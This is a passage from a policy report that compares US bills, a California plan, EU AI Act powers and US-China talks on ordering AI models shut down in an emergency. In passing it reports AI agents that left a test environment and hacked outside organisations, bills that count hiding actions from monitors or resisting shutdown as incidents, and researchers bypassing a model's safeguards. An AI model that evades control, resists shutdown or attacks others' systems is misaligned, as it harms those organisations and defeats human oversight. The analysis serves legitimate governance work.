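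The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in an emergency, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a much longer bill led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients traces it to a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Most of the bill deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more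 than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What is the trigger? | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What can an order stop? | Service to customers, and internal use at companies that also sell models; no mention of training | Training, internal use and service |
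| How long does it last? | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Where does the developer appeal first? | To the Secretary, within 48 hours | To a hearing in the Commerce Department, within 10 days |
| When can a court step in? | On a petition within 60 days of the order | After a final order, except on constitutional claims |
| What is the maximum penalty for disobeying? | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison if wilful |
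| Does anyone check compliance? | Homeland Security must | Section 8 requires no check |

### Waiting for an incident or acting on a risk

Homeland Security could give an order only after a covered incident. Most types of covered incident require no harm, but one requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that the developer or operator did not intend. The others include an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

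This last category is very wide. Read literally, it could include the agent that kept deleting a user's email, if the model behind it was expensive enough. The order would have to be proportionate, so Homeland Security probably could not withdraw a model from everyone because of one user's email, but it would have grounds to require some lesser action.

The FRONTIER Act requires no incident, but it sets a much higher bar for the danger. The Commerce Secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. The event must also be of a listed kind:

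- the model helps someone make or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon, in a way that isn't publicly available
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The bill doesn't make clear whether the risk or the harm must be imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to stop a model might read the definition broadly, and a court might disagree.

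The choice of trigger would have mattered in June. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the model hadn't hidden anything, resisted anyone or caused any known damage. Homeland Security would have had no covered incident to act on, and might have had to wait until someone used the method in a damaging attack. Commerce could have issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act the same day if it made a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent.

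To keep Fable 5 offline for longer, Commerce would have had to defend that judgement. One of Anthropic's best arguments, that rival models found the same flaws, would have been weaker than it looks. The bill excludes risks from information already available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic could have used this exclusion for flaws that were already public knowledge, but the rival models' findings alone would not have been enough. Those findings would still have been relevant to how much danger Fable 5 added.

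TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face, which helped prompt the bill, might not qualify under it. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". A company facing a shutdown order would have good reason to argue that the phrase covers its case. The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

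The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for tests, but stealing data and source code from one company probably falls well short of $1 billion in property damage, so Commerce would have had to show what the agents were likely to do next. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes a broader gap between reporting and stopping. Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident to Commerce, three of them even if no harm has occurred, but Commerce could stop a model only over a catastrophic risk, so it would learn of many escapes that it had no power to halt.

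Neither bill would have produced an order during the Hugging Face attack, because nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. The FRONTIER Act provides one source of warning besides the developer. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. That is quick for an audit but longer than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about 58 hours.

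### Training, internal use and customers

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model only for particular people, uses or channels, or only until a particular safeguard is in place. If the Act had been law in June, Commerce could have suspended Fable 5 until Anthropic added a better classifier, instead of restricting access by nationality.

The Kill Switch Act is weaker on training, which it never mentions. Its list of actions covers stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting down the technology, though the words "may include" allow others. An order to stop inference would probably interrupt reinforcement learning too, because the model has to run to attempt its tasks. It would do less to stop the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of data.

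Whether the bill covers a model used only internally depends on what else the company does. OpenAI sells access to large models, so an unreleased one would probably be covered if it had cost enough to develop. A company that built an equally dangerous model but sold nothing would be exempt. This exemption is odd because customers are often the first outsiders to notice something wrong with a company's model, and a company that sells nothing has no customers.

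### How an order would end

The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to keep obeying the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But a developer that took three months to repair its model would miss both deadlines, and the bill gives it no procedure for asking to restart. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when it had to negotiate a restart.

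The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Once the developer met those conditions, the Secretary would have to lift the order. A developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

Provisional orders expire after 45 days at most. A developer that asked for a hearing would get a decision within 30 days of applying, and the order would then lapse a week later unless Commerce replaced it with a final one. So if a developer applied the day after receiving the order:

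1 day + 30 days + 7 days = 38 days

A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Without renewal, a stop could last at most 45 + 90 = 135 days.

The weak point is the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order before Commerce issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. Commerce would hold the hearing itself, before an officer whom the Secretary may choose. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill Commerce could impose restrictions of the same length without a judge examining the evidence.

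The public might not see the evidence either, because Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of each within three days. The hearing is still an improvement on June, since the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove it was adequate. A few days without a judge seem reasonable in an emergency, but six weeks is a long time for a company to lose its main product on a preliminary judgement.

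### Penalties and proof that a system has stopped

Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an order, so disobeying for two weeks would cost at most $280 million. Some of the largest developers might pay that to keep a profitable model running. The FRONTIER Act's fines are lower, at $10 million per violation per day, but anyone who wilfully broke an order or directed someone else to do so could go to prison for up to ten years. An executive is likely to take that more seriously than a fine on the company.

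The Kill Switch Act also contains an exception that could undermine it. A violation doesn't count if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for late paperwork, but taken literally, it would also excuse a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time.

The bill is stronger on preparation and checking. Companies would have to build shutdown controls before any emergency. After an order, they would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users what was happening and confirm that they had complied. Homeland Security would have to verify their compliance through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. OpenAI's ten-day search for copies of its research model in July shows why a company's first confirmation may be wrong even when it is honest.

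Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to prepare in advance or to check that the developer obeyed. Commerce could demand an extra outside assessment only from the largest developers. A combined bill could take its shutdown controls and compliance checks from the Kill Switch Act and its deadlines and restart rules from the FRONTIER Act.

Both bills target companies that build or sell models, which leaves out most businesses that use agents. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the finding, but the gap is plausible and neither bill would do much to close it.

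### Whether an order would reach a cloud company

Under either bill, officials would not switch anything off themselves. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to a developer's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order. If the company couldn't or wouldn't do so, the order would have to go to a compute provider.

The Kill Switch Act would cover some cloud companies as sellers of AI. Amazon, for example, would fall under the bill if it earned $500 million a year from selling a covered system through Bedrock. The bill doesn't specify how to count revenue when a model is only one part of a larger product. A company that only rents out chips would be exempt because it neither operates nor sells the model. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and might be able to add such companies later.

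The FRONTIER Act binds anyone who knows of an order and "acts in concert or participation with" the developer in the activity Commerce has suspended. That would probably include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model for its developer. If Amazon had defied such an order and kept Fable 5 running on Bedrock, it would have faced the same penalties as Anthropic.

The provision is much less useful against a copy that someone else controls. In Brown University's hypothetical case of a firm running a modified model on leased machines, an order against the original developer would also cover the firm's version, but it wouldn't bind the firm or the data-centre operator unless they were acting with the developer. Commerce might be able to name the firm as a frontier developer, because the bill counts the computing used in the original training towards the modified version. The data-centre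 operator would then have to stop helping the firm once it knew about the order.

If an agent escaped and rented machines for itself, the cloud company hosting it wouldn't be working with any developer. Neither bill clearly gives the government power over that company, which may be the only one able to stop the agent.

### Two departments and one exclusive power

If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security and Commerce could each stop the same model, under different triggers and with different appeals. Some overlap is useful, because one department can act when the other is slow. But the FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8, which the Kill Switch Act does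 not do.

Homeland Security might reply that its orders respond to an incident that has already happened, so they don't depend on a future risk. That argument would be convincing if a model had hidden a trivial action from its monitor, but much less so if it had hidden preparations for an attack on the power grid, because fear of a catastrophe would be a large part of the reason for stopping the model. Homeland Security's authority would therefore be weakest in the most dangerous cases, and the developer could argue in court that the order was unenforceable.

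Congress could fix this by revising the Kill Switch Act to refer to section 8. It would still have to decide what happens if Commerce lifts its order but Homeland Security keeps its own. The simplest answer would be to let Homeland Security order a short stop after an incident and let Commerce decide on anything longer.

The exclusivity clause would also limit the use of export controls. If Commerce sent another letter like the one in June because it feared an imminent catastrophe, the developer could ask a court to declare the letter unenforceable. Commerce could try to avoid this by giving another reason, such as diversion of a model to foreign military intelligence, which was one of the grounds it gave in June. The developer would then have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason, which could be difficult when much of the evidence is secret.

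### The developer-held button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill itself.

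Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could reach ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. His concern is fair for a bill about "advanced" AI, but thresholds like those in the two House bills would largely address it. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

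A developer-held button would help a company that wanted to stop but lacked the tools, as OpenAI did in July. It wouldn't help if the developer hadn't noticed a problem or disagreed with the government about the danger. Officials couldn't misuse Kennedy's approach, but it leaves the decision with the party that would lose the most money from a shutdown.

### Where the federal bills stand

The two House bills went to committees on or soon after the day they were introduced, and the published record shows little movement since. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 24 September, Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act. Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write guidance on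 controlling agents.

Congress then turned to the midterm elections. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". At the end of the month, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that both chambers expected to be away for all of October. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors could reintroduce the same texts, but they would have to start the legislative process again.

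### California's plan

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws that included how to shut down dangerous models before they could do more harm. On 18 November he released recommendations for a state power to stop models. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

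The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* would have the developer act first. If the developer failed to contain its model, the state could order it to stop, using the least restrictive measure that would work. The order would remain binding while a court reviewed it. Developers now have 15 days to report serious incidents. Under the proposal, they would have 48 hours from when they learned of one.

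Letting the developer go first allows a more precise stop, but the state would need to set a deadline after which it could treat the developer as having failed. In June, officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which was too short for a serious investigation but could be too long in a fast-moving attack. Random Lengths News, a California newspaper, describes a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so the legislature would have to define when the state could act without waiting for the developer.

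The report's most practical idea is that developers should prepare containment plans and test them with their cloud providers. Neither federal bill requires this. For a model like Fable 5, which three cloud companies sold, a joint exercise would show how long each company takes to contain it and which other customers would lose service. It might also uncover copies the developer had forgotten.

California's plan would also go further than the House bills by letting the state cap the use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap could apply before any emergency, so it would be closer to a permanent limit on development than to a kill switch.

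The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If his successor takes them up, the power could reach well beyond California. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and either might find it easier to withdraw a model everywhere than to cut it off in one state. California officials could then end a service used in Texas, much as US federal officials ended one in Sweden.

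### What federal law might leave of the state's plan

The FRONTIER Act would override some state AI laws. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state requirements, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law they have in mind. The Kill Switch Act has no comparable provision.

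States could no longer impose new substantive duties on developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Shutdown orders aren't on the list, and the clause that makes section 8 exclusive applies only to the federal government. California could therefore argue that its power to stop a model would survive.

Much of what the state needs to use that power might not survive. The 48-hour reporting rule is clearly incident reporting, and requiring outsiders to verify a containment plan would probably count as auditing. A duty to have a plan and practise it with a cloud provider has a better chance of surviving, as long as the state doesn't require disclosure of the details. California might be able to order a stop but have little information for deciding when to do so.

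The bill would give some of that information back by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to Commerce. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred, only a day longer than California wants. Attorneys general could also sue developers for failing to report.

The ban on state rules has no delayed start date, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. If a court read the ban as covering existing laws, developers might have no working duty to report to either government for up to six months. The sponsors could avoid this by delaying the ban until the federal system is running.

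Even if the state kept its stop power, neither government would have a clear way to settle a disagreement. Suppose Commerce lifted its order because a developer had made the required repairs, but California thought the repairs inadequate. The developer could ask a federal court to rule that the state was obstructing federal policy, but it would have to decide whether to restart before the court ruled.

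### Objections and replies

Lawyers and politicians have criticised the idea of a government kill switch. In Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown and when one would be justified. Each House bill answers both questions, but the two bills' answers conflict, and the broad definition of a covered incident and the loose meaning of "imminent" leave officials wide discretion. The criticism applies more strongly to Kennedy's proposal, which lets the developer decide without an agreed trigger.

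Businesses worry about losing a model overnight. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards, but that clear requirements could make companies more willing to invest in AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that legislation could let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of on a vendor's assurances. Both points are reasons to prefer a law with published triggers to the improvised order that Anthropic received in June.

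*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, supports the bill's aims but argues that the new office in Commerce has too little backing for its work. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in its list of definitions, then makes this officer responsible for writing the rules, licensing the outside assessors, reviewing incident reports and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. A department without enough experts would probably either miss a real danger or rely on whichever company contacted it first.

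Supporters of the Kill Switch Act compare it to ordinary safety equipment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called for a "reliable off switch" when it endorsed the bill (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). The comparison best supports the duty to build the controls, which would be useful whoever gave the order. It doesn't settle whether the government should be able to use them against the developer's wishes.

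President Trump's administration has raised a different objection, arguing that heavy restrictions could make American companies less competitive, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). In September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. A company subject to a shutdown would certainly lose some business, but both House bills target individual models in an emergency, so most American developers could carry on as before.

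Trump's Commerce Department had also stopped a leading American model three months before he made that promise. The FRONTIER Act would have required the department to state its reasons, offer a hearing and obey a time limit. The White House may therefore have less to gain from the bill than developers do. Without the President's signature, its sponsors would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

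## Stops across borders: the EU's market powers and the missing international layer

The US bills and California's plan would create powers to stop AI systems, but the European Union already has one. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the bloc's executive, to ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market in all 27 member countries, and to fine a developer that refuses. By early December, the Commission had not announced any use of this power.

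No comparable power spans the EU, the United States and China. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has publicly accepted a duty to stop a system.

### What the Commission can demand from a developer

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and one model may power hundreds of chatbots and agents. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a sequence meant to escalate, with each step backed by fines.

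| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | When | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To check whether the developer meets its duties | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | The information was insufficient, or the EU's scientific panel has raised an alert about a systemic risk | The Commission sets a deadline for access |
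| 93 | Request a repair, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" | None stated |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke its duties or refused a request | The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

A developer that refuses a "request" to withdraw a model could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The AI Office cannot shut down a model itself, so the developer would still have to withdraw it.

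The power to evaluate matters almost as much, because a government that can't examine a model has to rely on the developer or its rivals for evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the weights, access to the machines that host the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. By comparison, METR had much less access at OpenAI in August.

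During a "structured dialogue", a developer may be able to avoid a formal measure by offering to reduce the risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can then make the offer binding. A binding decision would at least show which promises the regulator required, unlike the private bargain over Fable 5.

### How long a withdrawal would take

The Act sets no overall time limit for these steps, and the Commission doesn't always have to take them all. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures against a systemic risk. It doesn't require one before the Commission requests a withdrawal, and the dialogue is optional. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a withdrawal on the day it learned of a danger. It would then have to defend the request as necessary and appropriate, which would be hard without evidence from inside the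 company.

Fines take longer. The 21 days start on the next working day, and the Commission can extend them if the developer gives good reasons. A developer that wanted to delay could therefore keep its model on sale for several weeks before the Commission fined it.

The same regulation contains a quicker alternative. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, and its Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It also needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on first examination the developer seems to have broken the Act. The 21-day period applies to the procedure for fines,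 so it wouldn't delay an interim measure.

This interim power is the closest thing the EU has to an emergency stop, but it requires a breach as well as a danger. It is therefore weakest against a developer that has followed the rules and still produced something dangerous. If these rules had applied in June and Amazon had taken its findings about Fable 5 to the Commission, officials would have had to argue that Anthropic's safeguards fell short of its legal duties. Anthropic could have replied that no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

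It may also be open to challenge. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its basis and describes its subject as arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that a ban on selling a model goes well beyond that. Article 5 also sets no expiry date for interim measures and no conditions for ending them. The FRONTIER Act sets both for its orders, and in this respect the American bill is better than the European law.

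### Who supervises which system

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, products that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities supervise other systems.

If OpenAI's own chatbot misbehaved, the AI Office would deal with both the chatbot and the model behind it. If a Dutch software company built a hospital agent on the same model, the Dutch authorities would deal with the agent and the AI Office with the model. This split works well when only the agent is faulty, since the national authority can act without disturbing the model's other users. When the fault is in the model, every national authority relies on the AI Office to act.

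The EU also cannot fully enforce its rules against models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Developers replace frontier models quickly, so this gap should matter less each month.

The office is small for its job. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that it was adding 38 people when enforcement began. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the office has too few evaluators, it may find it easier to send questions than to test models. So far, it is only known to have sent questions.

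### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq to the 29th. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

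In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, didn't name the companies but said one subject of the investigation was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

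The Commission is the regulator with the widest powers, but by late November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it was still asking both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The Commission may not be able to do much with the answers. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, but a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the Commission has a better argument about those. It could also argue that the exemption no longer applies once the agents are inside another company's servers. If the courts rejected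 both arguments, the EU could have a product withdrawn from sale but would have little power over a more dangerous model that its developer kept for itself.

### Off the market but still running

Even a successful withdrawal could leave the model running. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of business. A developer could probably comply by refusing EU customers and serving everyone else as before.

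This definition depends little on where the machines are. If the EU had withdrawn Fable 5, an American customer might still have been able to use it on Amazon's machines in Stockholm, but a Swedish customer couldn't have used it even on the ones in Virginia.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would also do little to protect Europeans from agents run abroad. If an agent running in Virginia for an American customer gets into a Madrid hospital's network, the withdrawal won't stop it. It also won't stop an agent that runs on published weights, which the developer can't recall.

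The US order against Fable 5 took effect worldwide because it restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. The EU's powers apply mostly by location, and a company can check billing addresses and internet locations well enough to comply in one region. A narrower stop is usually an advantage, but here it protects European customers from a model while leaving Europeans exposed to harm from its use elsewhere.

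The EU has some indirect influence abroad because it sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover. A developer facing a fine of several billion euros might repair its model everywhere instead of keeping two versions. But the Commission couldn't order a worldwide shutdown.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China, home to the leading AI developers, have begun with talks. In May 2026 the Chinese government confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the US government on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). After a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, so the talks became the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication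 channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two sides were due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The announcement left out most of what an emergency channel needs, including a start date, which incidents would justify using it, and what each side would have to share. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted these gaps at the time in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

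US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and an exchange of good practice in testing models before release. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the channel has opened.

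The most specific result concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that both sides want a human involved before any major military operation begins. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported a more general remark by President Xi Jinping about keeping AI under human control.

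This is the closest either government has come to accepting a limit, and it concerns how each uses AI in war. It doesn't oblige either government to stop a domestic company's agent that has broken into a hospital in the other country, and neither has published any such duty.

### Notifying, consulting and ordering

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American developer and disables the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. An agreement between the two countries could require the US government to do any of the following:

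| Duty | What the US government would have to do | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the Chinese government that the agent came from an American company | An incident channel agreed in principle, with no published threshold |
| Consult | Discuss how to contain the agent, and when the developer may restart | A general dialogue about risks, with no published duty to consult during an incident |
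| Stop | Make the company halt the agent because a binding rule requires it | Nothing published |

Notification would be worth having even without the other two. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. When a hospital's computers go down, the government may not be able to tell which has happened. A prompt, credible warning could keep it from retaliating for an accident. Investigators could also learn from the warning whom to contact, which Hugging Face didn't know for a week.

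But a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The FRONTIER Act would require such reports in the United States, though it wouldn't have produced a warning in time for Hugging Face.

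Triolo suggests that a likely threshold is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but staff who receive many minor alerts may stop paying attention, as Citigroup's did in 2022.

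A channel between two countries also leaves out all other countries. According to VOA, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The agreement between the United States and China would not have required anyone to warn Australia.

### Proposals for a coordinated halt

A cross-border stop would need a trigger, a rule for deciding, a way to verify that the system had stopped, and a penalty for refusing. Several proposals include some of these elements.

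In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. This step would help most with verification. An evaluator inside a company could notice if the company was still training a model it claimed to have paused, which a foreign government would struggle to see. But letting evaluators in doesn't oblige a company to stop when they object. The other two steps depend on agreement among rivals, which is already a problem for Anthropic's own policy on pausing.

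Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superhuman AI until it is safe, have drafted a treaty with a much firmer trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. Each member would also prohibit dangerous AI research under its own law.

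10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 100

The treaty's limit is a hundredth of the amount at which the FRONTIER Act treats a company as a frontier developer, so frontier training would have to stop as soon as the treaty took effect. Nobody would need to decide in a crisis whether a particular model was dangerous. The draft is less useful against a model that has already escaped, because it would keep today's AI applications available, and agents like those that attacked Hugging Face run on models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

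Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which sounds more modest. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and two other organisations ask EU leaders to support the board. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They argue that the EU should be able to verify what developers claim about their computing use and test results, because the strictest duties now depend on the developers' own declarations.

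The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among national authorities but can't force them to adopt those rules. A similar technology board could agree on triggers and share evidence, but governments would still have to issue the orders. The EU seeks a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes for more success now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

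### A common trigger, with each country giving its own order

A coordinated halt doesn't necessarily need a world authority. Stock markets have no worldwide halt, but in the American market-wide halt each exchange stops under a rule it adopted beforehand, and nobody has to persuade the exchanges that morning. Countries could agree on triggers in the same way and then order their own companies to stop. For an escaped agent, such an agreement might work like this:

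| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent outside its operator's control is active inside computer systems in another member country |
| Decision | The country where the agent is running checks the evidence and issues a stop order within an agreed number of hours |
| Verification | The victim confirms that the activity has ended, and outside evaluators check that the developer has found every copy |
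| Enforcement | Each country punishes companies under its own law, and other members may restrict the sale of the developer's models |

The EU already has some of the powers needed for the last row. It can restrict a model's sale, but it would need to amend the AI Act to do so solely because a foreign company had ignored a stop order.

This scheme would have failed at the start of the July attack, when nobody knew where the agents were running, so an agreement would need a duty to help trace an agent as well as a duty to stop it. If a foreign company found a clue like the OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records, the company's government could send the clue to the US government, which could require the server's owner to answer within hours. A duty to help trace agents would be a much smaller concession than a duty to shut down a model, and it might save more time.

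### Objections to a cross-border stop

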